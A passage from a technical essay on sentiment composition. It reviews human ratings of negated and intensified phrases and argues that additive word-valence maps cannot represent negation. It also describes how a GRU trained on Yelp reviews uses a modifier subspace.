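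Negators also differ from one another. On positive words, "will not be" has an average effect of −1.066, "not" −0.959 and "never" −0.650. Kiritchenko and Mohammad attribute most of the spread among similar words to these differences. However, the averages for some negators are based on very few phrases. "Never" appears weaker partly because one of its seven phrases is "never better". Without that phrase, its average would be about −0.79, close to "may not" at −0.758.

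The ratings also bear on a dispute over whether "not very good" is worse than "not good". It comes out worse if "very" strengthens "good" and "not" then reverses the result. Taboada and colleagues considered this a fault, and their shift rule makes "not very good" the milder phrase. In SCL-NMA, "not very" lowers positive words by 0.961 on average and "not" lowers them by 0.959. These averages, which cover different sets of words, support neither ordering.

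### Whether the negator or the negated words matter more

Phrases from real sentences suggest somewhat different sources for the variation. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) fitted several models to 1,845 negated phrases from the Stanford treebank and tested the models on another 416. The treebank scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1.

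| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.280 |
| Reversal | 0.148 |
| Fixed shift | 0.145 |
| Separate shift for each negator and polarity | 0.139 |
| The same, plus memorised training phrases | 0.122 |
| Recursive neural network | 0.110 |

Both simple rules beat guessing by a wide margin. Giving each negator its own shift, with different values for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error by only about 4%. Socher and colleagues' recursive network, which follows the parse tree, reduced it by a further 21%. When Zhu and colleagues also gave the network the human rating of the negated part, the error fell only slightly more, to 0.106.

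In the treebank, the choice of negated words seems to matter more than the choice of negator. This is hard to reconcile with Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who attribute the spread mainly to negators, but the materials differ. SCL-NMA negates single words, while the treebank's negated parts can be long and grammatically complex, so a single valence score can miss more. Any model would also leave some error, because only three people judged each treebank phrase.

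### Negated words rarely become full opposites

It is less clear whether negating a negative word produces a positive phrase. Mohammad summarises the treebank results by saying that negators make negative words less negative, but not positive. In SCL-NMA, a word at −0.6 that rose by the average amount would reach +0.19, and "did not harm" has almost exactly that score. Both results put the phrase near neutral but on different sides of it, and the uncertain zero point of best-worst scaling makes it hard to tell which side is right.

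More recent ratings also place negated adjectives between the two opposites. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, had 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" one word at a time and rate them on a scale between two opposites, such as bad and good. Negation moved the ratings only part of the way towards the opposite adjective, so people rated "not good" above "bad" and "not bad" below "good". The participants had received feedback on their answers, which could have shaped their ratings, but 55 new participants produced the same pattern without it. Only some of the six adjective pairs, such as good and bad or beautiful and ugly, are plainly about sentiment, while others are about speed, size or temperature.

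Zuanazzi and colleagues also recorded how people moved the mouse cursor. For negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's side of the scale and began moving towards the opposite side only about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. Final ratings varied more for negated phrases than for affirmative ones, so a single target number for "not good" is less reliable than one for "good".

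Flipping the sign of a word's score is therefore a poor standard for testing a network. It would accept a score for "not excellent" that is the exact opposite of the score for "excellent", and reject the mildly negative score that people generally give negated praise. Researchers can safely predict the direction in which the sentiment should move, with rare exceptions such as "never better", but they need a rating of the particular phrase to know how far.

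Some systems learn the effect of negation from data instead of applying a rule. Mohammad describes lexicons that give each word two scores learned from tweets, one for ordinary use and one for use after a negator. Negation can then affect "good" and "better" differently, but "not better" and "never better" still receive the same score.

### Intensifiers and other degree adverbs

The early rules for intensifiers assume a regular effect too. Polanyi and Zaenen used the simple scheme of adding or subtracting one point. Taboada and colleagues instead give each modifier $m$ a percentage $p_m$:

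$$s(m\,w) = (1 + p_m)\,s(w)$$

"Very" strengthens a word's score by 25%, "really" by 15% and "extraordinarily" by 50%, while "slightly" weakens it by 50%. Modifiers can be stacked, so if "good" scores 3, "really very good" scores 3 × 1.25 × 1.15, or about 4.3. Because the score is multiplied, the same intensifier adds more to a strong word than to a weak one.

In the SCL-NMA ratings, an intensifier's effect varies with the word it modifies. "Certainly" raises the score of "important" by about 0.21 but lowers the score of "hope" by about 0.31, although both words are positive, so no single percentage can describe its effect. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found only one intensifier, "highly", that consistently and significantly raised the scores of positive words, while "extremely" and "very very" significantly lowered the scores of negative ones. This evidence suggests that people would rate "extremely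 awful" below "awful", but it is less certain that they would rate "extremely awesome" clearly above "awesome". The scale may be part of the reason, since a word that people already pick as the most positive in nearly every question has almost no room to rise.

Degree adverbs often change sentiment too little for people to notice. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that 35% of the degree-adverb phrases with positive words, and 37% of those with negative words, differ from the bare word by less than the least perceptible difference. The counts they list give 27% and 33%, so either the text or the counts must contain an error. Either way, for roughly a third of these phrases, a network that ignored the adverb would agree with human judgement about as well as one that responded to it.

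A test of intensifiers has to be more precise than a test of negation, because the average effect of a negator on a positive word is about 13 times the least perceptible difference, compared with about three times for a degree adverb. If individual phrases varied equally around both averages, detecting the smaller effect with the same confidence would take about 21 times as many phrases. This is an underestimate, because the average of 0.2 for degree adverbs ignores the direction of each change, so random variation in the ratings inflates it, and rises and falls don't cancel. Degree adverbs also include words that should strengthen and words that should weaken, so a researcher should test "extremely" separately from "fairly".

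A modifier's grammatical label predicts its effect poorly. "Less" is a degree adverb, but it lowers positive words by 0.835 on average, nearly as much as a typical negator. Zhu and colleagues also measured 319 words that weaken others and found that three of them, "barely", "unlikely" and "superficial", shifted sentiment about as much as some negators. If a test sorted modifiers by label, the expected change from "less good" would be small, and a network that treated the phrase correctly could score worse.

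Modals have a smaller and less regular effect than negators, though they usually move both positive and negative words closer to neutral. "Would have been" lowers the scores of positive words by an average of 0.491, and "can" lowers them by 0.208. Polanyi and Zaenen set the valence of a word in a modal context to zero, and Taboada and colleagues ignore most such words. This is too drastic for isolated phrases, since "would be very easy" still scores 0.431, against 0.598 for "easy". The rule makes more sense for full sentences like "This should have been a great movie", which implies a disappointment that people rating a short phrase might not have in mind.

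### Phrases that mix positive and negative words

Sentiment can also shift without any word from the usual lists of modifiers. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2016) presents a second lexicon, SCL-OPP, which contains 311 two-word and 265 three-word phrases from tweets. Each phrase has at least one positive and one negative word, as in "happy accident". The lexicon also includes the 602 individual words in those phrases. Eight people answered each best-worst question.

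"Breaking" scores −0.500 alone, but "breaking free" scores +0.172 and "heart breaking moment" scores −0.797. Grammar only partly predicts such results. A phrase is negative 53% of the time when a positive adjective precedes a negative noun, and 59% of the time when a negative adjective precedes a positive noun. The patterns are reliable mainly when the positive word is an adverb. A positive adverb before a negative adjective, as in "incredibly slow", gives a negative phrase 89% of the time, though this is based on only 18 phrases.

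The positive adverb in "incredibly slow" intensifies the sentiment of "slow". Some adjectives do the same, such as "great" in "great loss" and "epic" in "epic fail". "Great" can also express praise, so whether it carries its own sentiment or strengthens that of the next word depends on what that word is. A researcher therefore cannot list every modifier in advance and assign every other word a fixed valence.

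One of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baselines gives a phrase the polarity of whichever word has the score furthest from zero. For two-word phrases, adding the scores gives the same polarity, because the score further from zero determines the sign of the sum. The baseline was right for 66.9% of two-word phrases, compared with 56.6% for always guessing the more common polarity. Adding accurate human scores for the two words would therefore give the wrong polarity for about a third of these phrases.

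A classifier trained on the words' human scores and parts of speech reached 74.9% on the same phrases. Adding the words themselves as input raised this to 82.0%. Two words with the same score and part of speech can therefore combine differently with a neighbouring word. The researchers chose these phrases because they were difficult, and most phrases in reviews are probably much easier.

### Sentiment that does not follow from the parts

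The sentiment of a phrase can be predictable from its parts even when it isn't the sum of their sentiments. For example, a reader who knows the words "not" and "good" and how they combine can work out what "not good" means. Linguists call a language compositional when the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, use a stricter version in which each part has to contribute the meaning it has on its own, whatever surrounds it. "Ruler" fails this test because a reader needs more of the sentence to know whether it means a king or a measuring stick.

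Dankers and Titov measured how far examples depart from the strict version by training tree-structured networks with and without a bottleneck, which limits how much information each part of the tree can pass upwards. The bottleneck does little harm when a phrase can be worked out piece by piece, because the network then needs to pass up only the result for each piece. They first tried this on arithmetic with planted exceptions, in which a zero sometimes took its value from a distant number, and the bottleneck reduced performance most on the exceptions. They then ranked sentiment classification examples by the difference between the two networks. This ranking depends on how a particular kind of network processes text, so it is less direct evidence than human ratings.

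Idioms are the extreme case. In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey (2019) took an existing collection of idioms and calculated a sentiment score for each one from the dictionary scores of its words. They found no discernible relation between these scores and the labels people had given the whole idioms. A different dictionary might have revealed a weak relation, but the ratings of the separate words are close to useless for these expressions, and a network has to learn the sentiment of the whole phrase from examples of its use.

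## What one score per word can and cannot represent

People rate "not good" well below "good" and "not bad" well above "bad". A word valence map gives "not" a single score, and adding that score to those of "good" and "bad" cannot lower one and raise the other. A better method of reading scores from the network would not remove this limit, because it comes from adding one fixed score per word. How much it matters depends on which phrases a text contains and what the map is used for.

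### Measuring an interaction

Two words interact when the score of a phrase differs from the sum of the scores of its words. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives "not, good" and "not, bad" in film reviews as examples. To measure the difference, let $s$ be the readout for a text, $m$ a modifier and $w$ the word after it:

$$I(m, w) = s(m\,w) - s(m) - s(w) + s(\text{empty text})$$

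The last term corrects for double counting. If the readout for an empty text is +0.2, then $s(m)$ and $s(w)$ both include that 0.2, but the phrase includes it only once. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) uses the same formula for any two parts of an input. The formula gives zero when the parts don't interact, because adding one part then has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

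Take invented scores of +1 for "good", −1 for "bad", and 0 for "not", "extremely" and the empty text:

| Phrase | Score of the phrase | Sum of the word scores | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| not bad | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| extremely good | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| extremely bad | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A recurrent network can learn phrase scores like these, since Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained one on a toy language with the same values.

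No single score for "not" removes both interactions. If its score is $n$, the interactions become $-2 - n$ for "not good" and $2 - n$ for "not bad". To make both zero, $n$ would have to be −2 and +2 at once. Similarly, "extremely" would need a score of +1 before "good" and −1 before "bad".

Subtracting one interaction from the other gives a simpler test:

$$I(m, \text{good}) - I(m, \text{bad}) = [s(m\ \text{good}) - s(m\ \text{bad})] - [s(\text{good}) - s(\text{bad})]$$

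The scores for the modifier alone and for the empty text cancel out, leaving the change in the gap between "good" and "bad". Without a modifier, "good" scores 2 points above "bad". "Not good" scores 2 points below "not bad", and "extremely good" scores 4 points above "extremely bad". An additive map can't represent these changes because it adds a fixed number for each modifier, which shifts both phrases equally and leaves the gap at 2.

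In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) treat the four readouts in the interaction formula as heights above the corners of a rectangle. A plane passes through all four points only if the interaction is zero. They call a feature's effect a main effect if the feature doesn't interact with any other. An additive map treats every word as if it had only a main effect.

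### Reading the size and sign of an interaction

An interaction can be positive even when the phrase is negative. Suppose "bad" scores −1, "awful" scores −2 and the two together score −2.5. The separate scores sum to −3, so the interaction is +0.5. Tsang and colleagues use the same pair of words to argue that an interaction makes a poor score for a phrase. In this example, the second negative word adds less than it would alone, which can happen in any network whose response flattens out. A non-zero interaction is therefore weak evidence that a word is a modifier. A negator should lower the scores of positive words and raise those of negative words, so a researcher has to test it with both.

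The formula's result also depends on whether it is applied to probabilities or logits. In a bag-of-words model with a constant of zero, let "awesome" and "delicious" each have a weight of +2. The probability of a positive label is 0.50 for an empty text, 0.88 with one of the words and 0.98 with both. For these probabilities, the formula gives 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, even though the model only adds the words' weights. It gives zero for the logits, so Tsang and colleagues use the logit for classification.

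It is also unclear how to represent a text with a missing word. Researchers often substitute a padding symbol or a vector of zeros, but Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that a network may behave erratically on such unfamiliar input. Researchers can instead draw replacements from real text, either at random or to fit the remaining words. A word that fits before "good" will often be "very", so the second option would partly compare "not good" with "very good". Comparing the gap between "was good" and "was bad" with the gap between "not good" and "not bad" reduces this problem, because it doesn't require leaving a word out.

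Measured interactions between words can be large. Dhamdhere and colleagues expected negation to appear as an interaction between the negator and the sentiment word, and thought that a network without one "needs fixing". Their network was convolutional rather than recurrent, and was trained on film reviews. For each pair of words in a hundred test sentences, they averaged the interaction over versions of the sentence with other words removed. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation produced an interaction worth 78% of the sentence's total effect on the output. "Both" strengthened "inspiring" by 10%.

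A less obvious pair was "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review, with an interaction of 48%. The main effect of "A" was nearly zero, so a word valence map would list it as neutral. Dhamdhere and colleagues think the network used "A" as a sign that "crisp" came at the beginning. The example shows that a word with a score near zero can strongly affect its neighbour. We can't tell from these examples how common such interactions are, because Dhamdhere and colleagues picked them for being interesting.

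### Why an additive map cannot represent negation

The argument against the map has three premises:

1. The map gives each word one number, which is the same in every text.
2. The score of a phrase is the sum of its words' numbers, plus a constant.
3. Negation lowers the scores of positive words and raises the scores of negative words.

If each word has a fixed score and the scores are added together, putting "not" before a word always changes the total by the score of "not". But "not" should lower the total before "good" and raise it before "bad". One score cannot do both, so adding fixed word scores cannot represent negation.

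The argument depends only on the direction of each change, so it doesn't assume that negation reverses a word's score exactly. It also applies to the fixed-shift rule, because the direction of the shift depends on the word. With a shift of 4, "good" moves from +3 to −1, while a negative word at −3 moves to +1. The entry for "not" would have to be −4 for the first word and +4 for the second. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo cite evidence from Zhu and colleagues that adding to a word's score describes negation better than multiplying it, but a single entry for "not" would still have the wrong sign for one of these two words.

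The two rules differ if a text negates only positive words. A score of −4 for the negator then reproduces the fixed shift exactly. No single score can reproduce reversal, though, because "good" still has to fall by 6, from +3 to −3, and "excellent" by 10, from +5 to −5.

Converting the sum into a probability doesn't help either. A higher sum always means a higher probability of a positive label, so "not" would still move the probability in the same direction for "good" and "bad".

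A similar argument applies to intensifiers, which should raise the valence of positive words and lower that of negative ones. The premise about English is weaker here, because human ratings of intensified phrases are much less regular than ratings of negated ones.

The argument rules out a faithful additive map of a network that handles negation correctly, but such a map could still exist for a network that lowers its readout at every "not", whatever comes next.

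### The best single score for "not"

An additive map can still be roughly right about some phrases. The average effects of negators in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* make it possible to calculate how well the best one would do. If the other words keep their human scores, the constant with the smallest total squared error is the average change over all 336 negated phrases, 265 with positive words and 71 with negative ones:

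$$c = \frac{265 \times (-0.926) + 71 \times 0.791}{336} \approx -0.56$$

The phrases with plain "not", 45 with positive words and 14 with negative ones, give almost the same result.

For positive words, the constant has the right sign but is only about three-fifths the size of the average drop. "Good" has a score of 0.556, so the map puts "not good" at about zero, while the average effect of "not" on positive words would put it near −0.40.

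For negative words, the constant increases the error. A word at −0.6 should rise to about +0.19 after a negator, but the map lowers it to −1.16, below the end of the scale. The map therefore gives "not bad" a lower score than "bad". Its average error on negated negative words is 1.35, compared with 0.79 for a map that ignores negators.

The constant also depends on the mix of phrases. With equal numbers of positive and negative words, it would be −0.07, and negators would look almost neutral. A score near zero for "not" can therefore mean either that "not" has little effect or that two large, opposite effects cancel out. The researchers' choice of phrases set the ratio at 265 to 71, so −0.56 does not estimate the score "not" would get from a network trained on Yelp reviews. A bag-of-words model trained on reviews may also give "not" a negative weight simply because unhappy customers use the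 word more often.

A model that learns all its scores together can adjust the scores of "good" and "bad" as well as "not". If it has to fit the invented scores for "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", and each occurs equally often, the least-squares solution gives every word a score of zero and misses every phrase by 1. With "extremely" in place of "not", the solution is +1.5 for "good", −1.5 for "bad" and 0 for "extremely", which misses every phrase by only 0.5 and gets all four signs right. An additive map's errors are therefore more serious for negation, where it can get the sign wrong, than for intensifiers, where it gets only the strength wrong.

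In ordinary text, most sentiment words appear without a negator. If nine out of ten uses of "good" and "bad" are unmodified and the rest follow "not", the best scores are +0.8 and −0.8, with 0 for "not". These scores are nearly right for the unmodified words but have the wrong sign for every negated phrase.

### Linearising removes interactions

The input projection of Maheswaranathan and colleagues comes from a linearised network, which treats "not bad" as "not" plus "bad" whatever the original network does. To see what this does to the interaction formula, suppose that the linearised network starts at the fixed point $h^*$ and reads two steps of text, with an empty step wherever a word is missing:

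| Text | Readout |
|---|---|
| Two empty steps | $w \cdot h^* + b$ |
| "not", then an empty step | $w \cdot h^* + b + N$ |
| An empty step, then "bad" | $w \cdot h^* + b + B$ |
| "not bad" | $w \cdot h^* + b + N + B$ |

Here $N = w \cdot J_{rec} J_{inp}\, x_{\text{not}}$ and $B = w \cdot J_{inp}\, x_{\text{bad}}$. In the interaction formula, the constant terms cancel, leaving $(N + B) - N - B = 0$. The result is zero for any values of the two matrices, so finding no interaction in the linearised network is not evidence that the original network lacks one.

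Tsang and colleagues explain that the interaction formula is a discrete version of a mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. Linearising keeps only the first derivatives, so it omits this interaction.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that both Jacobians depend on the chosen fixed point. The interaction disappears because the calculation uses the same input Jacobian for "bad" before and after the network reads "not". If that matrix is recalculated at the hidden state "not" produces, the effect of "bad" can change. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used this approach in 2020 to look for modifiers.

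Scoring a word alone or averaging its effect over many texts doesn't force the interaction to be zero, but neither method records it.

### Ways around the argument

A word valence map can be used as a list of the network's responses to separate words, without adding the scores up. This use is reasonable and supports claims such as "awesome" moving the readout more than "good" does. But without a rule for combining scores, the list can't be used to predict the response to "not good".

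The rule could be something other than addition. With −1 for "not" and 2 for "extremely", multiplication gives the correct score for all four modified phrases in the invented example. But these numbers are multipliers, not valences, and a reader needs to know which words multiply and which add. If "no" and "bad" had the same score, any rule that used only the scores would give "no problem" and "bad problem" the same result.

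Dankers and Titov trained a small tree-structured network that received only the sentiment of each word, not the word itself, and learned its own rule for combining them. It usually predicted positive for two positive parts, negative for two negative parts, neutral if one part was neutral, and otherwise something in between. Such a network can hardly learn phrases like "drop dead gorgeous", whose sentiment depends on the particular words. If "not" counts as neutral, the network also cannot distinguish "not" from "the".

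Another option is to score words in their context. Many methods do this with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the word is added to the text, taken over every order in which the words could be added. In "not bad", with the invented scores, "not" adds 0 if it comes first and +2 if "bad" is already there, so its value is +1. "Bad" adds −1 if it comes first and +1 if "not" is already there, so its value is 0. The two values add up to +1, the correct score for the phrase. In "not good", "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 0.

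These scores avoid the contradiction by letting the number for "not" vary with context, but they therefore don't give each word a single value. Jumelet and Zuidema object that scores for single words combine each word's own effect with its interactions with other words. From the +1 for "not" in "not bad", a reader can't tell whether "not" is positive by itself or only because of the word after it. Averaging +1 and −1 to get a single entry for "not" gives zero, so the opposite effects cancel out again.

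Finally, the map could include common phrases as separate entries. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo note that adding pairs of words to a bag-of-words model significantly improves its accuracy. In a model that counts both words and pairs, the weight for a pair acts as an interaction term, added to the scores of its two words. If "not" scores 0 and "good" scores +1, the model can represent the negation by giving "not good" a weight of −2, which brings the total to −1.

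A separate entry is probably the best solution for phrases such as "never better", because the scores of the individual words predict the valence of the phrase poorly. A list of pairs works less well as a general account of "not". It needs an entry for every word that "not" might modify, and a vocabulary of 90,000 words allows about 8 billion ordered pairs. Most never occur, but a rare pair may have too few examples for the model to learn its weight. A list of adjacent pairs also has no entry linking "not" to "good" in "not a very good film".

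### Three meanings of "capture"

In one sense, word valence scores capture negation if a reader can work out from them what "not" does to "good" and to "bad". An additive map cannot show this for a network that handles negation correctly.

"Capture" could also mean that the map predicts the network's output on modified phrases. How well it does so depends on which phrases are tested. For example, judged against the human ratings, an entry of −0.56 for every negator gives the right direction of change for 264 of the 336 phrases (79%), but it is wrong for all 71 negated negative words. With fewer of those in the sample, the percentage would be higher, even though the map would contain no more information about negation.

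A third possibility is that word scores serve as the base term of a fuller model, which adds a correction when a modifier comes before the word. In the invented example, "good" has a base score of +1 and a correction of −2 after "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later built a model of this kind, with a base term analogous to bag-of-words weights. The base score should describe the word in unmodified text, so "good" should score +1, not the +0.8 that results from mixing in negated uses. A map of base scores can be accurate even though it leaves out negation, but it does not show how large the corrections are.

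## How gated recurrent networks process "not" and "extremely"

In 2020, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied how "not" changes the hidden state and the effect of the next word. They began with an artificial language in which they had set the effect of every modifier, then turned to their most accurate network, the GRU trained on Yelp reviews.

### A toy language with two modifiers

The toy language has words with values of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, which stand for "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome". It also has two modifiers: "extremely", which doubles the value of the next word, and "not", which reverses the sign of the next four words. The researchers gave the modifiers different ranges because they had seen signs of this difference in the Yelp data.

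Each training review consisted of 50 random words, except that "not" could not appear within four words of another "not", and "extremely" could not directly follow itself. The network had to give the running total after every word, so the correct output was +1 for "good", +2 for "extremely good" and −1 for "not the the the good". Having a correct answer for every word makes the task easier to learn than real sentiment classification, where a network gets one label per review. Success on the toy language therefore shows that a GRU can represent modifiers, but not that it can learn to do so from review labels alone.

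The trained GRU had a line attractor, and sentiment words moved its state along the line, as in the 2019 study. The modifiers pushed the state off the line. It stayed off for one step after "extremely" and four after "not", matching the ranges the researchers had chosen.

To see what a push off the line does, they calculated the input Jacobian at $h_{mod}$, the state just after a modifier, and used it to approximate the next update:

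$$h_t \approx F(h_{mod}, 0) + J_{inp}(h_{mod})\, x_t$$

The 2019 study calculated this matrix only at fixed points. Using the fixed point nearest to $h_{mod}$ would not have revealed the modifier's effect, because that point lies on the line, where words have their ordinary effects. With the matrix recalculated at $h_{mod}$, the approximate readouts averaged about 92% of the size of the real ones.

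The researchers also found that "extremely" pushed the state mainly along a mode that dies out almost immediately, while "not" pushed it along a pair of slower, oscillating modes. When they removed the fast mode from the state after "extremely", the modifier no longer affected "bad". When they removed the oscillating pair, "not" no longer affected "bad" in "not the the the bad".

### How a state can reverse the effect of a word

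An invented example with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Suppose "good" raises the readout by 2 through unit A and lowers it by 1 through unit B, and "bad" does the opposite. Suppose also that "not" pushes unit A onto the flat part of its response curve, where new input hardly changes it, and that "extremely" does the same to unit B.

| State before the word | Units that still respond | Effect of "good" | Effect of "bad" |
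|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | A and B | +2 − 1 = +1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| After "not" | B | −1 | +1 |
| After "extremely" | A | +2 | −2 |

The weights for "good" and "bad" are the same in every row, and only the state changes. A real network would need other units to cancel the constant amount that a flattened unit adds to the readout, and it would probably spread the computation over many units. Gates can also control a word's effect.

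### Finding modifiers among 10,000 words

Nobody had defined the modifiers in the Yelp reviews, so the researchers needed a way to find them. They put the GRU at a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, had it read one word, and measured how far the input Jacobian had changed:

$$\Delta J_{inp} = J_{inp}(h_{mod}) - J_{inp}(h^*), \qquad h_{mod} = F(h^*, x_{mod})$$

They summarised each change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A large norm means that the word changes how the network processes later input.

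Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated this for the 10,000 most common words. Most of the changes were tiny and a few were very large. They counted a word as a modifier if the norm of its change exceeded 0.1. They describe this threshold as arbitrary but report that their results were not particularly sensitive to it.

The search found "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" without using a list of English modifiers. It also found words that few linguists would put on that list, including "zero", "two", "poisoning" and "worst". "Zero" makes sense in restaurant reviews because "zero stars" and "five stars" are opposite verdicts, so the contribution of "stars" depends on the number before it.

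"Worst" and "poisoning" are harder to explain. The norm counts any change in how the network responds, so a strongly negative word could pass the threshold just by leaving later words less room to lower the readout. It could also pass by moving the state along the line, if words have slightly different effects at different points on it. Either way, a word valence map would list "worst" as very negative but omit its effect on neighbouring words.

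The method can also miss modifiers because it tests one word at a time and always starts from the same point on the line. For example, it would not detect "anything but" as a unit.

### Modifier barcodes

The norm measures how much a modifier changes the network's responses, but not which words it affects or in which direction. For that, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo calculated what they call a barcode:

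$$\text{barcode}_{mod}(x) = w \cdot \Delta J_{inp}\, x$$

The vector $x$ is one-hot, so multiplying the matrix by it selects the column for one word. Applying the readout weights $w$ to that column gives a change in the readout. If "great" normally adds 0.5 and its value in the barcode of "not" is −0.7, "great" adds about −0.2 after "not". A barcode value of −0.3 would also have the right sign for negation, but "great" would still add +0.2.

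The barcode is closely related to the interaction between two words. Suppose the network starts at $h^*$, reads two steps of text, and has an empty step wherever a word is missing. The interaction between the modifier and $x$ is then

$$w \cdot [F(h_{mod}, x) - F(h_{mod}, 0)] - w \cdot [F(h^*, x) - F(h^*, 0)]$$

The first half is the word's effect when it follows the modifier, and the second half is its effect when the network's state is on the line. Replacing each half with its linear approximation gives the barcode, $w \cdot J_{inp}(h_{mod})x - w \cdot J_{inp}(h^*)x$.

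The researchers calculated barcodes for 100 positive and 100 negative words, which they chose by their bag-of-words weights. The values for "the" were close to zero. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", positive words moved in the negative direction and negative words moved strongly in the positive direction. No single score for "not" can represent this pattern, which the network learned from review labels alone.

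However, barcodes measure the readout at the moment the network reads the word, and part of that response fades over the next 50 or so steps. If a modifier changes the temporary part more than the lasting part, the barcode would overstate the modifier's influence on the final prediction for a long review.

### Negators and intensifiers in one plane

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo next asked how many directions the network uses for modifiers. They collected the hidden states after the words that had passed the threshold, applied principal components analysis, and kept only directions at right angles to the line attractor, which they call the modifier subspace. Two components accounted for 96.2% of the variance, so nearly all the differences between modifiers lie in a plane.

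In this plane, "not" and "never" are on one side and "extremely" and "very" are on the other. The network mostly uses opposite ends of the same directions for negation and intensification, rather than separate directions for each. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also mark "but", "five" and "zero" among the words in the plane.

The earlier plots of the network's activity did not show these directions. They showed only the two directions in which the state varies most over whole reviews, and modifiers push the state in other directions. An analyst who kept only the directions with the most variance would have missed how the network handles "not".

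The two components have broadly similar barcodes and differ mainly in how fast they decay. After a modifier, the first component shrinks with an average time constant of 2.6 words, and the second with an average of 4.3. The word "stars" responds strongly to the first component but not to the second, and "zero" and "five" move the state only along the first. A number therefore affects "stars" mainly when the two words are close together, as they usually are in reviews.

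### How far a modifier reaches

If a component shrinks exponentially with time constant $\tau$, the share left after $k$ further words is $e^{-k/\tau}$. A tenth is left when $k = \tau \ln 10$, or about $2.3\,\tau$. The first component therefore falls to a tenth after about 6 words, and the second after about 10.

| Words between the modifier and the affected word | First component left | Second component left |
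|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 46% | 63% |
| 6 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also measured the total distance from the line for two individual words. This distance decayed with a time constant of 2.7 words for "not" and 1.9 for "extremely", so a tenth of it is left after about 6 and 4 words respectively. They write in one place that a modifier's scope lasts "tens of tokens" and in another that it lasts a few words. Their averages support the shorter figure, since less than 1% of even the second component is left after 20 words, though the effects of some modifiers last longer than average.

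In this analysis, scope depends only on distance. In "the food was not awesome, but the staff were lovely", "not" should have no effect on "lovely". Six words separate the two, counting the comma, so a tenth of the first component and a quarter of the second would remain. The opposite error occurs with the film that "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Ten words separate "doesn't" from "intelligent", so most of the negation would have faded before the network reached "intelligent", which the negation should affect.

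But the researchers measured the decay by feeding the network empty steps after the modifier, so they could not have detected a response to grammar. In a real sentence, a comma or "but" might push the state back to the line sooner, and other words might keep it away for longer. This is plausible because "but" is itself one of the modifiers. The experiment gives the default rate of decay but does not show what the network does at the end of a clause.

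Recurrent networks can learn something about grammatical scope. In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) studied how an LSTM trained to predict text handles negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that normally need a negation or a similar context. The network linked these words to the contexts that allow them and appeared to be sensitive to the scope of those contexts. The researchers took the scope from parse trees.

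The distance between a negative word and a word like "ever" is a poor guide to whether the negation covers it. According to *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), the part of the sentence structure directly above the negative noun phrase must also contain the polarity item, in this case "ever". "No critic who saw the film has ever praised it" is therefore grammatical, while "The critic who saw no film has ever praised it" is not, even though "no" is closer to "ever" in the second. A network trained to predict text is penalised for mistakes like this one, but a sentiment network gets only one label for an entire review, so its training does much less to make it learn exactly where a negation ends.

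### Removing the modifier subspace

The states after "not" and "extremely" could lie in a plane without the network using that plane to change the effects of other words. To test whether it does, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran the GRU as usual but, after every step, removed the part of its hidden state that lay in the modifier subspace. For this experiment, they defined the subspace with three components instead of two.

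The network was tested on three short reviews, both intact and with its modifier subspace removed. The first review was "This movie is awesome. I like it." The second added "extremely" before "awesome" and "definitely" before "like", and the third used "not awesome" and "don't like". The intact network gave the three reviews clearly different readouts, in the right order. Without the modifier subspace, the readouts followed nearly the same path, so the network processed "not awesome" much like "awesome", though it still added up the sentiment words normally.

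Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no visible effect on these reviews and barely changed accuracy on the whole test set. Removing the modifier subspace lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words of every review did.

The random subspace is a weak comparison. In a hidden state with hundreds of entries, three random directions contain on average less than 2% of the state's squared length, so removing them would do little in almost any network. A harder test would remove three directions that are as active as the modifier subspace but unrelated to modifiers. The selective damage is better evidence. Removing the modifier subspace did not make the network worse at adding up "awesome" and "like", which should have happened if the subspace were simply important to the network in general.

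The experiment shows that the network needs these directions to process modifiers, but not that moving the state along them is enough to change the effect of the next word. The network's initial state is some evidence that it is enough, because this state lies partly in the modifier subspace and strengthens the effect of a review's first words, even though no intensifier precedes them.

### A formula that begins with the word valence map

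Maheswaranathan and Sussillo summarised the mechanism in a formula for the input Jacobian after a modifier:

$$J_{inp}(h_{mod}) \approx J_{inp}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} s_p A_p, \qquad s_p = (h_{mod} - h^*) \cdot m_p$$

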